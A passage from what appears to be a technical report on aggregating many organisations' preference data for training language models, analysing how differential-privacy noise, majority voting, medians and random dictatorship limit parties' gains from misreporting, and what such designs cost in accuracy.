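Values of ε common in privacy work therefore give only a weak guarantee against misreporting. With an ε of 1.97, a party could still gain as much as three quarters of the difference in value between its worst and best outcomes by lying.

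### Calculating the gain from the noise

The limits in the table apply when the developer knows only ε. A developer who has chosen the noise can often calculate a lower limit, because common kinds of noise do not produce the worst case that ε allows. For this reason, Ghazi and Issa (2023), in *Total Variation Meets Differential Privacy*, recommend tracking influence alongside ε and δ. For example, when an agency adds Laplace noise to a single number, influence is 1 − e^(−ε/2). At ε = 1 this is 39%, compared with 46% in the worst case.

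The difference is much larger for Gaussian noise over many answers. Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, argue that no single pair of ε and δ can accurately describe how privacy loss builds up over repeated releases, and they use one number, μ, instead. A system has a guarantee of μ if telling two neighbouring datasets apart is at least as hard as telling whether a single number came from a bell curve centred on 0 or one centred on μ, both with a standard deviation of 1.

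For a noisy vote, μ takes three steps to calculate:

1. A party that switches its vote moves two counts by one vote each, a combined distance of √2.
2. Dividing by the noise gives μ = √2/σ for one answer.
3. Over several answers, the μ's combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so T answers give μ = √(2T)/σ.

*Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (2026) notes that the rule in the third step is exact, even when later questions depend on earlier answers. Ghazi and Issa give the influence for a known μ as 2Φ(μ/2) − 1, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The most that a party can gain is therefore

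2Φ(√(2T) / (2σ)) − 1

In the 250-organisation example, where σ is 40, the cap is 1.4% for one answer. That matches the 1.4 percentage points that one switched vote gained on the close question Q. The cap rises to 14% for 100 answers and 42% for 1,000. Calculating the cap from ε would have given 71% for 100 answers and more than 99% for 1,000.

With the Confident aggregator, each threshold check contributes a μ of 1/σ1, because one switched vote changes the highest count by at most one. For the digit student, with at most 640 checks and 283 answers, the combined μ is 0.62 and the cap is 24%. The worst-case ε for the same run is 3.16, which would give a cap of 92%.

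A party can come close to the cap only if it cares about the combined effect of many labels. Suppose an organisation wants the student to be brief, but the longer answer gives the better advice on all 1,000 prompts put to the vote. A model trained on the organisation's honest data votes for the longer answer every time. Suppose also that every vote is nearly tied, and that the student learns to be brief if more than half the labels favour the shorter answer. With honest data, the student learns to be brief about 32% of the time. If the organisation falsifies its data so that its model always votes for the shorter answer, this rises to about 66%. The false data changes only about 14 labels on average, but the total typically varies by about 16 labels by chance, so 14 more can easily change which answer gets the majority.

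An organisation that cared only about the share of labels that went its way could never gain more than 1.4% by misreporting, however many questions there were. Developers cannot assume that parties judge a student this way, because parties care about how it behaves after training.

If k parties lie together, Dong and colleagues' rule for groups multiplies μ by k, so five organisations lying together could each gain up to 62% over 100 answers, compared with up to 14% for one lying alone.

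### How much noise a 5% cap needs

A developer can also choose the largest acceptable gain and calculate the noise needed to stay within it. To cap the gain at 5%, μ must be about 0.125, so σ must be about 8√(2T). The table shows how often the less popular answer would win with this much noise on question P, which split 230 to 20, and on Q. The last column shows the result for 5,000 parties split 2,600 to 2,400, the same proportions as on Q.

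| Answers released | σ needed | P, 250 parties | Q, 250 parties | Q, 5,000 parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36 | about 1 in 54,000 | 42% | about 1 in 23,000 |
| 100 | 113 | 9% | 48% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 357 | 34% | 49% | 35% |

For 1,000 labels, the noise on each vote count is typically larger than the number of voters. Even if all 250 organisations agreed, the answer nobody chose would win 31% of the time. With 250 organisations, a developer therefore cannot both strictly limit what each can gain by lying and get 1,000 usable labels.

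As with privacy, the same noise does less harm when there are more parties. With 5,000 parties, σ stays at 357 but every margin is 20 times as large, so the losing answer almost never wins on P. Close questions need even more parties. The developer would need about 21,000 to reduce the losing answer's chance of winning on Q to 5%.

The table also shows that cutting the number of answers from 1,000 to 10 reduces the noise needed by a factor of ten, which favors a student that can learn from few labels. The first PATE paper trained its digit student on only 100 released labels, so using such a student may be a more practical way to discourage lying than recruiting thousands more parties.

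### Why a data-dependent ε promises less

Lopsided votes reduce both the calculated privacy loss and how much a party can change the outcome by lying. On 100 questions like P, with σ = 40, one party that switches every vote changes the probabilities of the whole set of labels by at most 0.15 percentage points. But it would be wrong to tell the parties in advance that lying can gain them only 0.15 percentage points.

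That figure and a data-dependent ε hold only for the votes actually cast, as does the margin guarantee for a vote without noise. No party knows those votes in advance, so a party that expects close contests has to consider a possible gain of up to 14%. Misreporting by others can also turn a lopsided vote into a close one.

*Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz, 2010) distinguishes two guarantees about honesty. Honesty is a *dominant strategy* if it is a party's best choice whatever the others report, which is what strategyproofness requires. It is an *ex-post Nash equilibrium* if it is best whenever everyone else is honest, whatever their real preferences are. A data-dependent figure supports neither guarantee, because it covers only one set of reports. A developer who wants to tell parties that honesty is nearly their best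 choice has to use the worst-case calculation. Most of the low values of ε in the PATE papers are data-dependent, so they cannot be used for this.

### Measuring the gain in an experiment

Few researchers have measured how much noise reduces the reward for lying. *Towards Prior-Free Approximately Truthful One-Shot Auction Learning via Differential Privacy* (Reusche and Della Penna, 2021) reports a small preliminary test with auctions instead of preferences. Reusche and Della Penna trained a neural network to allocate three items among five bidders and set the prices, adding noise to the part of the training that penalises gains from false bids. Each bidder valued each item at either 0 or 1. For a sample of valuations, they tried every possible false bid by one bidder and retrained the network each time.

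| Noise multiplier | Largest gain from a false bid | Lowest revenue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.337 | 1.99 |
| 0.03 | 0.346 | 1.86 |
| 0.05 | 0.151 | 1.71 |
| 0.09 | 0.198 | 1.19 |

Moderate noise roughly halved the largest gain, but more noise increased it again and cut the lowest revenue by 40%. Some of the remaining gain is probably luck, because each retraining draws new noise and picking the largest of many results favours lucky draws. At noise multipliers of 0.05 and above, the results for an honest bidder varied about as much as those for the bidder who lied.

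A developer with party models can avoid this problem. After retraining one party's model on false data, the developer can put the exact vote counts from before and after into the erfc formula, which gives the probabilities without random draws. The result is a lower bound on the possible gain, because the party may think of a better lie than any the developer tries.

### When any report is almost as good as the truth

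A small cap on how much a party can gain by lying also caps how much it can gain by being honest. Pai and Roth credit Nissim and colleagues with raising this drawback first. If the cap is 5%, a party gains at most 5% by submitting honest data instead of false data. A party that worries about its privacy may therefore prefer to submit something false, and a party short of time may answer at random.

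Nissim and colleagues also show that lying can be the best choice whatever others do, even in a system with strong privacy. Their example uses McSherry and Talwar's *exponential mechanism*, which picks an option at random, with a probability that grows exponentially with the option's score. A software seller chooses between a price of 0.5 and a price of 1, and scores each price by the revenue it would bring in if the buyers' reported valuations were true. Every buyer prefers the lower price. Reporting a low valuation always makes the lower price more likely, and the buyer can still buy at either price.

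With 100 buyers, all willing to pay slightly more than 1, and ε = 0.1, honest reports lead to the higher price about 92% of the time. One buyer who lies lowers that chance by less than half a percentage point. If all 100 lie, the lower price is chosen 92% of the time, and the seller's average revenue per buyer falls from 0.96 to 0.54. Each buyer gains very little by lying, but all have the same reason to do it, and the guarantee for one buyer gives almost no protection against 100 who act alike. A shared AI system would face the same danger if many parties independently discovered that the same exaggeration helped them.

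#### Holding parties to what they report

Nissim and colleagues' remedy is to choose randomly between two procedures. Usually the system makes a private choice based on everyone's reports, which limits how much a participant can gain by lying. Occasionally it ignores the reports, picks an outcome at random, and makes each participant act as if its own report were true, which penalizes lying.

In one example, a government can afford two of three retraining programmes, and each candidate ranks all three. A candidate might falsely rank their second choice last to improve the chance that their first choice is funded. Under the lottery, the government sometimes funds a random pair and places each candidate in whichever of the two they ranked higher. If that pair leaves out the first choice of a candidate who lied, that candidate ends up in the programme they like least.

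The lottery makes honesty strictly best if

(chance of the second procedure) × (chance of drawing an outcome that exposes the lie) × (loss when it does) ≥ 2ε

For the retraining programmes, each of the three pairs has a one-in-three chance, and the smallest loss from a lie is a third of the scale, so the government would have to use the random procedure at least 18% of the time at ε = 0.01. The condition can't be met if ε is above about 0.056. Nissim and colleagues show, however, that the overall loss of quality shrinks as the population grows, roughly in proportion to √(ln n / n) for n participants.

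The penalty works best when the possible reports are clearly different. If people can report any point on a line, a lie that moves the report only slightly incurs almost no penalty, so only lies above a certain size are ruled out. Xiao (2012) also points out in *Is Privacy Compatible with Truthfulness?* that forcing people to act on their reports can reveal what they reported. The combined system is then no longer differentially private.

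#### Adding noise to an honest rule

Xiao answers the objection by starting with a rule that is already strategyproof and adding noise to its input. The system counts how many participants gave each report, adds random whole numbers to the counts, and runs the strategyproof rule on the noisy counts. For any given draw of noise, this is like running the original rule with some imaginary participants added. Honest reporting was already each participant's best choice regardless of who else took part, so it remains the best choice. The system also adds a fixed number to every count to avoid negative counts. Xiao warns that rounding negative counts up to zero instead might destroy the guarantee.

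Whether a party can gain by misreporting can depend on where the noise is added. Suppose two people at points 0 and 2/3 on a road from 0 to 1 want a bus stop near them. The exponential mechanism is more likely to choose locations with a small total distance to the reported points. If the second person falsely reports point 1, every location has the same total distance, so all are equally likely, and the stop is on average 5/18 of the road from that person. If the person is honest, locations beyond 2/3 become less likely, so the stop moves towards 0 on average and the expected distance rises. The second person therefore gains by lying at every ε. Choosing the median location is strategyproof, and it remains so if the system adds noise to the counts and then takes the median.

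The same argument applies to a noisy vote between two answers. A vote for an answer can only raise its chance of winning, so a party that cares only about that answer and casts its own vote never gains by voting against its preference. This exact guarantee comes from majority voting, and adding noise preserves it.

#### When parties value their privacy

A party that dislikes revealing anything may still gain by misreporting under an exactly strategyproof rule. Xiao shows that this can happen if the system chooses a location by the noisy median and also publishes the noisy counts. In a large population, one person's report may have almost no effect on the location, but the published counts still reveal something about that person, who would then do better to give a fixed false answer. PATE avoids this particular problem by keeping the counts secret.

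Chen, Chong and colleagues (2012), in *Truthful Mechanisms for Agents that Value Privacy*, show that voters who value privacy can still have reason to vote honestly when the system publishes only the winner. They assume that a voter loses little privacy from an outcome that would have been about equally likely however they voted. In their two-candidate election, the system adds Laplace-like noise, in whole votes, to the lead and announces the winner.

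For any given draw of the noise, if switching one vote would not change the winner, the voter gets the same result and the same loss of privacy either way. If it would change the winner, an honest vote elects the voter's preferred candidate and a lie elects the other one. Honesty is best as long as the voter cares more about who wins than about the small loss of privacy, which the system can reduce by lowering ε.

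This works even in lopsided elections. A voter then has very little chance of deciding the result, but Chen and colleagues prove that the expected difference in harm from lost privacy between voting honestly and lying shrinks with that chance. The ε needed depends on how much voters value their privacy, not on the number of voters. On average, the winner's support falls short of the most popular candidate's by fewer than 1/ε votes, or 10 votes at ε = 0.1. The paper slightly overstates the privacy this noise provides, because a switched vote moves the lead by two, which makes the guarantee 2ε. A developer can correct for this by doubling the noise.

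#### What the replies leave open

Both replies concern people who report their preference directly and care about the result of one decision. In the system built from party models, one dataset determines a party's votes on every question, and the party cares about a student trained on all the labels. The organisation that wanted a brief student had a reason to lie even though each vote was between two answers. The general cap still applies to it, but the exact guarantee doesn't.

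Neither reply solves the problem of effort. A party loses less privacy when its vote has less influence, but judging two answers carefully takes just as much work. Suppose an organisation would pay £10,000 to have its preferred answer released on Q. With σ = 40, getting its own vote right is worth about £140 on Q and about 15 pence on P. An organisation that asks its experts to compare hundreds of answers may reasonably decide that the result isn't worth their time.

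A developer could encourage effort by adapting Nissim and colleagues' remedy. On a random share of prompts, each organisation would receive the answer its own party model prefers instead of the student's answer, so careful, honest data would directly improve the service it gets. If false data made those answers worse by half the scale, and the cap on gains from the shared student were 5%, the developer would need to use the party model's answer on about 9% of prompts. Deterring a slight exaggeration would take a larger share of prompts, because it would do less damage to the organisation's own answers. The party model would also have to stay in use after training, and only that organisation should see its answers, because they carry no noise to hide the organisation's data.

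## Combination rules that make honest reporting the best choice

Noise discourages lying by giving each report very little influence on the result. Under some voting rules, honesty is a party's best choice even when its vote decides the result. The simplest such rule is a majority vote between two answers, and this holds with or without noise in the count.

Majority voting also works for many questions at once if preferences are *separable*, meaning that the answer a party wants on one question doesn't depend on the answers released on the others. Barberà, Sonnenschein and Zhou (1991) proved in *Voting by Committees* that any rule that then rules out manipulation and leaves every combination of results possible must vote on each question separately. The threshold can differ between questions, as long as extra support never hurts an answer. A developer could therefore require 150 of 250 votes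 before the system gives risky advice, and honest reporting would still be best.

All this assumes that a party's model votes as the party would. If the model makes mistakes, the party may gain by submitting false data that corrects them.

### What a third answer changes

Suppose the 250 organisations choose among three answers, and their models cast 100 votes for A, 95 for B and 55 for C. C's supporters prefer B to A. If everyone is honest, A wins. If six of C's supporters vote for B instead, B wins by 101 to 100, and those six get their second choice rather than their last. If the counts were 98, 98 and 54, with ties going to A, a single supporter of C could make B win by switching its vote.

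Noise reduces the incentive to lie but doesn't remove it. With a standard deviation of 40 votes on each count, one C supporter that switches to B raises B's chance of winning by about 0.9 percentage points and lowers C's by 0.5 and A's by 0.4. An organisation that rates C at 1, B at 0.9 and A at 0 gains about 0.3% of its rating scale by switching. If it rated B below about 0.58, it would do better to vote honestly, because C still has some chance of winning.

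A run-off between the top two answers would solve this problem, since B would beat A by 150 to 100. But it creates another if A's supporters prefer C to B, because 41 of them can vote for C in the first round. The run-off is then between C and B, and C wins by 155 to 95.

No other way of counting avoids the problem entirely. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite, in independent work, proved what economists now call the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. It covers any rule that picks a single winner from voters' rankings without using chance, when voters may hold any ranking. For every such rule, at least one of these statements is true:

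- Some voter can gain by misreporting in at least one situation.
- One voter, the dictator, always gets its first choice.
- The rule can only ever choose between two of the options.

*Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) extended the theorem to rules that use chance. If voters submit rankings, every strategyproof rule amounts to a lottery over simpler rules. In each simpler rule, either one voter alone determines the result or only two fixed options can win.

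One of Gibbard's examples is to draw two options from a hat and hold a majority vote between them. PATE on preference data works much the same way if a language model writes two candidate answers at random and the party models vote on them. But the best answer may not be drawn. If all the parties rank A above B and B above C, the system still releases B a third of the time.

With three or more options, a strategyproof rule that never releases an answer everyone likes less than some other answer must be a *random dictatorship*. The system draws one party by lot and releases its first choice. A party gains nothing by lying, because its report matters only if it is drawn, and then the system releases the first choice it reported.

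Payments can also reward honesty, but Kleine Buening and colleagues consider them often impractical.

### When a student combines the votes

Voting on two answers at a time doesn't guarantee honesty once a student generalises from the results, because the parties' preferences are then no longer separable. The case of the organisation that wanted a brief student shows this.

The same thing can happen with a single prompt. Developers often give each pair of answers the label that the majority chose and then train a reward model on those labels. According to Halpern and colleagues, this ranks answers by the Copeland rule, which counts how many pairwise majority contests each answer wins. Suppose the organisations vote on all three pairs of answers to one prompt, with ties going to the answer that comes first in the alphabet:

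| Contest | Honest votes | After one organisation lies |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 130–120, A wins | 130–120, A wins |
| B against C | 150–100, B wins | 150–100, B wins |
| A against C | 125–125, A wins the tie | 124–126, C wins |

With honest votes, A wins two contests and gets the highest score. The lying organisation ranks B first, A second and C last, but votes for C over A. Each answer then wins one contest, so the three tie, and the student might choose each a third of the time. If the organisation rates B at 1, A at 0.3 and C at 0, its average rating of the chosen answer rises from 0.3 to 0.43.

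Meir, Procaccia and Rosenschein's *Algorithms for strategyproof classification* (2012) studies a similar problem, in which each party labels some examples and may lie so that the trained classifier matches its own labels more closely. If every party cares about the same set of examples, variants of random dictatorship are strategyproof and come close to the best possible result. *Strategyproof Learning with Advice* (2024) reports that when the system must choose among three ways of labelling the examples, a strategyproof rule that doesn't use chance can multiply the minimum number of errors by a factor proportional to the number of parties. A lottery can keep the expected number of errors within three times the minimum.

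### Why a median resists exaggeration

When the parties are choosing a quantity, their preferences often have a simple structure that makes deterministic strategyproof rules possible. Suppose five organisations want answers of 100, 150, 200, 300 and 350 words, and each likes a result less the further it moves from its ideal length in either direction. Such preferences are called *single-peaked*.

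| Rule | Everyone is honest | The 300-word organisation reports 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 220 words | 300 words |
| Median | 200 words | 200 words |

Averaging the reports gives the organisation that exaggerates exactly the answer length it wants. The median counts its report only as one vote for "more than 200", however large the number. The organisation could move the median only by reporting less than 200, which would make the answers even shorter.

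In *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, Moulin (1980) identified all the rules of this kind that are strategyproof, efficient and treat the parties alike. Each rule adds some fixed ballots, fewer than the number of parties, to the parties' ideals and takes the median. A developer that wanted to favour longer answers could add two ballots for 1,000 words. The median of the seven numbers would be 300, and no organisation would have a reason to lie.

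Moulin left multidimensional choices for later research. A language model's answers differ in many ways at once, so a median for reward models has to work in many dimensions.

### A median for reward models

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method called Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates). They analyse it mathematically and report no experiments.

In their setting, k is the number of parties, not the number of changed models as before. The developer gives each party n pairs of answers to compare. As in the earlier linear party models, party i's reward for answer a to prompt s is θ_i · φ(s, a), where φ(s, a) contains d known features and θ_i contains the party's weight for each. The method assumes that this form fits the party's true preferences.

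A policy π is the system's way of choosing answers, and z_π is the average of φ(s, π(s)) over the prompts the system will receive. Party i's utility is θ_i · z_π, and welfare is the average utility of all k parties. A party misreports by labelling its pairs as if it had different weights, but it can't choose the pairs.

The method has four steps:

1. Fit a separate reward model to each party's comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula. This gives estimated weights θ̂_i.
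2. Form a confidence set C_i, which contains all the weights θ that are reasonably consistent with party i's labels:

   √( (θ − θ̂_i)ᵀ Σ_i (θ − θ̂_i) ) ≤ const · √( (d + ln(k/δ)) / n )

3. Pick one set of weights from each C_i and take the median of each weight separately. Repeat for every possible combination of picks, and collect the resulting medians in a set 𝒞.
4. For each policy π, find the lowest value of θ · z_π over all θ in 𝒞. Deploy the policy whose lowest value is highest.

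In step 2, Σ_i is the average of x·xᵀ over party i's comparisons, where x is the difference between the two answers' features. It makes the confidence set narrow for features that varied a lot in the comparisons and wide for features that hardly varied. The number δ is the chance that some confidence set misses the weights its party used, and is unrelated to the δ of differential privacy. Step 4 is the pessimistic part because it evaluates each policy by the worst case the data allow.

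The main assumption is that the achievable values of z_π form a hyperrectangle, or box, meaning the system can set each feature anywhere between its limits regardless of the others. Suppose every feature runs from −1 to 1 and the weights are known exactly. The best policy then sets each feature to 1 if its median weight is positive and to −1 if the median is negative. With an odd number of parties, the median weight is positive exactly when most parties' weights are positive. The method therefore amounts to a majority vote on each feature, and a party that exaggerates a weight still has only one vote.

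Without the box, a party can gain by exaggerating. The two answers in the earlier two-labeler example had features (1/2, 1/2) for a and (3/4, 0) for b, so more of feature 1 meant less of feature 2. Suppose three parties have weights (0.5, 0.2), (1, 0.4) and (0, 1). The median weights are (0.5, 0.4), so a wins with a score of 0.45 against 0.375 for b. The first party prefers b. If it reports (1, 0.2), the median becomes (1, 0.4) and b wins with 0.75 against 0.7. Real answers involve many such trade-offs, such as between brevity and detail.

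#### How much a party can still gain

If the assumptions hold, then with probability at least 1 − δ, party i's gain from misreporting is at most

const · κ_i · √( (d + ln(k/δ)) / n )

κ_i = max over π of √( z_πᵀ Σ_i⁻¹ z_π )

This is the bound of order κ√(d/n), which leaves out the logarithm. The coefficient κ_i measures how well party i's comparisons cover the behaviour of every policy the developer might deploy. It is large if some policies rely heavily on features that hardly varied in the comparisons. The party can't change κ_i by lying, because κ_i depends only on the pairs, not on the labels.

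The proof shows that the remaining gain from misreporting comes from error in estimating a party's own weights. If the developer knew party i's weights exactly, party i could not gain by misreporting, even if the other parties' weights were uncertain. But the developer has to estimate party i's weights from a limited number of noisy labels, so an honest party that slightly prefers more of a feature may appear to want less of it. The party can reduce that risk by exaggerating its preference.

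The median annotator in Community Alignment made 67 comparisons, so with 15 features √(d/n) is 0.47. With 10,000 comparisons it falls to 0.04. These figures must still be multiplied by κ_i and an unspecified constant, so they aren't percentages of a party's utility. If a party has fewer comparisons than there are features, its data can't determine all its weights.

#### How much welfare the method loses

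When the parties are honest, Kleine Buening and colleagues put the loss of welfare, compared with the best policy π*, at no more than

const · √( d·ln(k/δ) / k ) + const · k · √( (d + ln(k/δ)) / n ) · κ*

where κ* is the largest value, over all the parties, of √(z_π*ᵀ Σ_i⁻¹ z_π*). Without the logarithms and κ*, this is √(d/k) + k√(d/n). The first term is the cost of using a median instead of an average, and the second is the cost of estimating weights from limited data. The same limit applies if parties follow any strategy that is always at least as good for them as the alternatives. Such a strategy may exaggerate a weight but never reverses its sign, and exaggerating makes it less likely that the developer gets the sign wrong.

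The first term is too optimistic in general. The proof assumes that the median approaches the average as the number of parties grows, which holds for symmetric distributions but not lopsided ones. Suppose 60% of parties give a feature a weight of −0.1 and 40% give it a weight of 1. The average is 0.34, so the best policy sets the feature to 1, but the median is −0.1, so the method sets it to −1. The loss is 0.68 per party, however many parties there are.

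The second term grows with the number of parties. For 250 parties with 15 features and 67 comparisons each, k√(d/n) is 118, and each party would need almost a million comparisons to bring it down to 1. The method may do much better than this limit. On any one feature, the median can't move further than the largest error in a single party's weight, so the factor of k may come from how the proof adds up errors.

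### The price of strict honesty

Without an assumption like the box, strictly ensuring honest reporting can greatly reduce welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that every strictly strategyproof method has cases in which it achieves no more than about 1/k of the best possible welfare.

The proof turns an election into an alignment problem. Each candidate becomes an answer with a feature of its own, and each party rates its first choice at 1, its second choice just below 1 and everything else near 0. A strategyproof method that doesn't use chance would then be a strategyproof voting rule. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, it must either always choose the favourite of one party, the dictator, or choose between only two answers. In the first case, the dictator's favourite could be everyone else's last choice, and the dictator's second choice could be everyone else's favourite.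 The method would then choose an answer with a total rating of about 1 over one with a total of about k, the number of parties. In the second case, every party could rate both available answers near 0, so the method would choose an answer with a total near 0 even though each party rates another answer at 1.

Random dictatorship does badly when the best option is a compromise that is nobody's first choice. Suppose each of the 250 organisations has a different favourite, which it rates 1, and they all rate the same compromise 0.99 and everything else 0. The compromise has a total rating of 247.5. Whichever organisation the lottery draws, its favourite has a total rating of only 1, about 0.4% of the compromise's total.

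The proof that no other lottery can do better has a gap. It relies on Gibbard's 1977 theorem, which applies only if honesty is best for every set of ratings that fits a party's ranking, but the proof shows this for just one set of ratings per ranking. A lottery that depends on how strongly parties feel might therefore do better than 1/k.

The results on classifiers are less discouraging because labels can't produce such an extreme case. If two parties each agree with a compromise on 99% of examples, they must agree with each other on at least 98%, so whichever party the lottery picks, the other gets a result close to what it wants. A lottery does worse when parties that could accept the same compromise would not accept each other's favourites.

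### Random dictatorship in impact space

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (August 2026) leaves aside the problem of estimating preferences from noisy labels and asks which rules are strategyproof once the parties report their weights. It also assumes linear rewards. Let z be a prompt with two candidate answers that the system may encounter in use, α_z the first answer's features minus the second's, and p_z the probability that the system picks the first. The system's *impact* is

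ψ = average over z of (p_z − ½) · α_z

Party i's welfare, relative to a system that picks at random, is θ_i · ψ. Two systems with the same impact ψ are therefore equally good for every party, even if they answer individual questions differently. The possible impacts form a convex shape, the *impact space*, and a single model can achieve any impact in its interior.

In this space, a rule is strategyproof exactly when it gives each party its favourite impact from a menu that depends only on the other parties' reports. A party can't add to its menu by lying. This description covers every strategyproof rule but doesn't give an explicit list, which the paper notes is a long-standing open problem even for lotteries over a few options.

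The paper identifies one large family of strategyproof rules, *voting by issues*. The parties vote on each pair of answers, the system ignores how strongly they feel, and extra votes for an answer never make the system less likely to choose it. Majority voting and random dictatorship both belong to this family. Random dictatorship chooses each answer with a probability equal to its share of the vote, so on question Q, where the organisations split 130 to 120, the more popular answer would have a 52% chance.

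The developer doesn't have to keep 250 models, because one model can reproduce this lottery's impact. The match is exact if that impact lies inside the space, and as close as desired if it lies on the boundary. The model generalises across questions without giving parties a reason to lie, because the parties are assumed to care only about the overall impact. The developer has to fix each party's chance of being drawn before seeing any reports.

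The paper also finds that ordinary pooled training is strategyproof in a special case, where the training questions match those the system receives in use, the labels contain no random errors, and the system chooses answers with the probabilities it learned instead of always picking the highest-scoring one. An and Du, by contrast, describe work showing that annotators can gain by misreporting under the Borda count implicit in pooled training. The special case is fragile partly because real labels are noisy, so a party can gain influence, as in the two-labeler example, by picking its preferred answer more consistently than it honestly would.

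Random dictatorship doesn't guarantee a minimum level of welfare. It does worst when a few parties feel strongly about something and a large majority weakly prefers the opposite. To see how often this happens, the researchers fitted linear preferences to people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model answers. The language-model data covered 2,387 Community Alignment annotators and 15 features. On all four datasets, random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the best possible welfare. When choices contained little randomness, it also spread welfare more evenly than the other methods tested. Some Community Alignment annotators still fared worse than they would have with a system that chose at random. The researchers treated the recorded choices as honest, so the experiments measure how much welfare the rule loses, not whether it changes people's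 behaviour.

### Median, lottery and noisy vote compared

With only two answers, the median is the same as a majority vote. The table compares majority voting with a lottery that draws one of the 250 organisations for each question, and with a noisy vote whose noise has a standard deviation of 40. As before, the organisations split 230 to 20 on question P.

| Rule | Losing answer wins on P | Losing answer wins on Q | Most one party can change an answer's chance |
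|---|---|---|---|
| Median or majority | Never | Never | 100 percentage points |
| Lottery | 8% | 48% | 0.4 points |
| Noisy vote | About 1 in 10,000 | 43% | 1.4 points |

All three rules make honesty the best choice if each question has two answers and the parties care about each question separately. With more answers, the lottery remains strategyproof, but the noisy vote only limits the gain from lying. The median needs an ordered scale, or features that the system can adjust independently.

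If the parties care about how a student behaves overall, drawing a new organisation for each label no longer guarantees honesty, but drawing one organisation for all the labels does. The organisation that wanted a brief student would have no reason to lie, because its data would be used only if it was drawn, and they would then determine everything the student learned. However, the organisations that weren't drawn, 249 of them, would have no influence on the student.

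None of the three rules gives much weight to minorities with strong preferences. Suppose 200 organisations prefer answer X with a strength of 1, and 50 prefer Y with a strength of 5. Compared with a coin toss, releasing Y raises total welfare by 25. Majority voting releases X, which lowers welfare by 25, and the noisy vote lowers it by almost exactly the same amount. The lottery picks Y a fifth of the time and lowers welfare by 15 on average. If the developer counted the strengths that parties report, the total would be more accurate when they were honest, but they would again have a reason to exaggerate.

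The exact median and majority offer no differential privacy. Liu, Lu and colleagues argue in *How Private Are Commonly-Used Voting Rules?* that exact voting rules still provide enough privacy if an observer is sufficiently uncertain about the other votes. This helps an organisation little if its rivals already know most of the other parties' preferences.

The lottery limits each organisation's influence but can expose the vote of the one it draws. If only one organisation supports an answer and the system releases that answer, an observer who knows the other votes can tell how that organisation voted. Over 100 separate draws, each organisation has a 33% chance of being drawn at least once. *Trading Off Voting Axioms for Privacy* (2023) describes earlier work on the conditions under which random dictatorship satisfies differential privacy.

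The developer can meet them by adding imaginary ballots, such as ten for each of the two answers. A switched vote then changes either answer's chance by a factor of at most 11/10, so each draw has an ε of about 0.095. Honesty remains the best choice because a party's ballot still helps only the answer the party votes for. But the imaginary ballots also raise the losing answer's chance on P from 8% to 11%, and they give an answer that nobody supports about a 4% chance of winning.

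## What the design costs in capability

A student model trained on a noisy vote usually performs worse than a single model trained on everybody's data. The loss has several causes, and reducing one can increase another. For example, using more party models makes the noise matter less but leaves each model with less data.

### Measuring each loss separately

Quality can fall at four points. Each party model learns from only part of the data, the noise sometimes makes the wrong answer win, the aggregator leaves some questions unanswered, and the student learns imperfectly from the answers it gets. A developer can separate these losses by changing one thing at a time. Running many models also takes computing time.

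| Source of loss | What to compare |
|---|---|
| Less data per model | One model trained on all the data, and an exact vote of the party models |
| Noise | The exact vote and the noisy vote, on the same questions |
| Unanswered questions | A student trained on noisy answers to every question, and one trained only on the answers released |
| The student | The noisy vote and the student, on new questions |
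| Computing | Processor time and memory for one model and for the whole system |

With images, the score at each stage is the share of correct labels. Preferences have no correct labels, so the developer has to ask the parties to judge some held-out questions, then check how often each stage's answer matches the one most of them chose. The pooled model leans towards whoever supplied the most comparisons, so a vote could score higher than it on this measure. The developer should also report separate scores for the questions the aggregator left unanswered, because these tend to be the divisive ones and a good overall average can hide poor results on them.

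Measuring the loss in capability is harder for generated text because the result depends on how the system picks each token. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026), in *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, report that they first compared a private system that sampled its tokens with a baseline that always took the most likely one, and about 12 points of the apparent loss in accuracy had nothing to do with privacy. They also warn that repetitive text makes the loss from privacy look small, because models stuck in the same loop choose the same tokens. The share of unanimous tokens rose from 82.5% in 16-token passages to 96.1% in 256-token ones.

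### PATE's students and ordinary training

In a 2018 paper, Papernot and colleagues compared PATE students with models trained directly on the private data. The results are eight years old and concern images and census records, not preferences.

| Task | Party models | Answers released | ε | Student | Ordinary training | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 250 | 286 | 1.97 | 98.5% | 99.2% | 0.7 |
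| House numbers (SVHN) | 250 | 3,098 | 4.96 | 91.6% | 92.8% | 1.2 |
| Census records (Adult) | 250 | 524 | 1.90 | 83.7% | 85.0% | 1.3 |
| Printed symbols (Glyph) | 5,000 | 10,762 | 2.03 | 75.5% | 82.2% | 6.7 |

Glyph lost about five times as many points as any other task. It has 150 symbols to identify, and some are hard even for people to tell apart, such as a comma and an apostrophe. At least 10% of the images carry the wrong label, and some symbols are five times as common as others. Dividing 65 million images among 5,000 models left each with 13,000, an average of about 87 per symbol, with fewer for the rare ones. The student had about 72 released answers per symbol, while ordinary training used all 65 million labelled images. The paper doesn't measure these effects separately, so it can't show which mattered most.

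The ranking changes when the loss is measured as the relative increase in errors instead of in percentage points. The digit student's error rate was almost twice the ordinary model's (1.5% against 0.8%), while the Glyph student's was a little over a third higher.

How much accuracy the student loses when fewer answers are released depends on the task. On house numbers, with the older Laplace rule, a student trained on 500 released answers reached 82.7% accuracy, and one trained on 1,000 reached 90.7%. That eight-point difference is larger than the gap between student and ordinary training in any row of the table. On digits, going from 100 answers to 1,000 raised accuracy by only 0.1 points. Releasing few answers to discourage lying therefore works only for a task as easy to learn as the digits, and nobody has shown that preferences are that easy to learn.

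On Glyph, the run with the Interactive aggregator strengthened privacy, cutting ε from 2.03 to 0.84, but the student's accuracy fell a little further, to 73.2%.

### How accuracy falls as the data are divided

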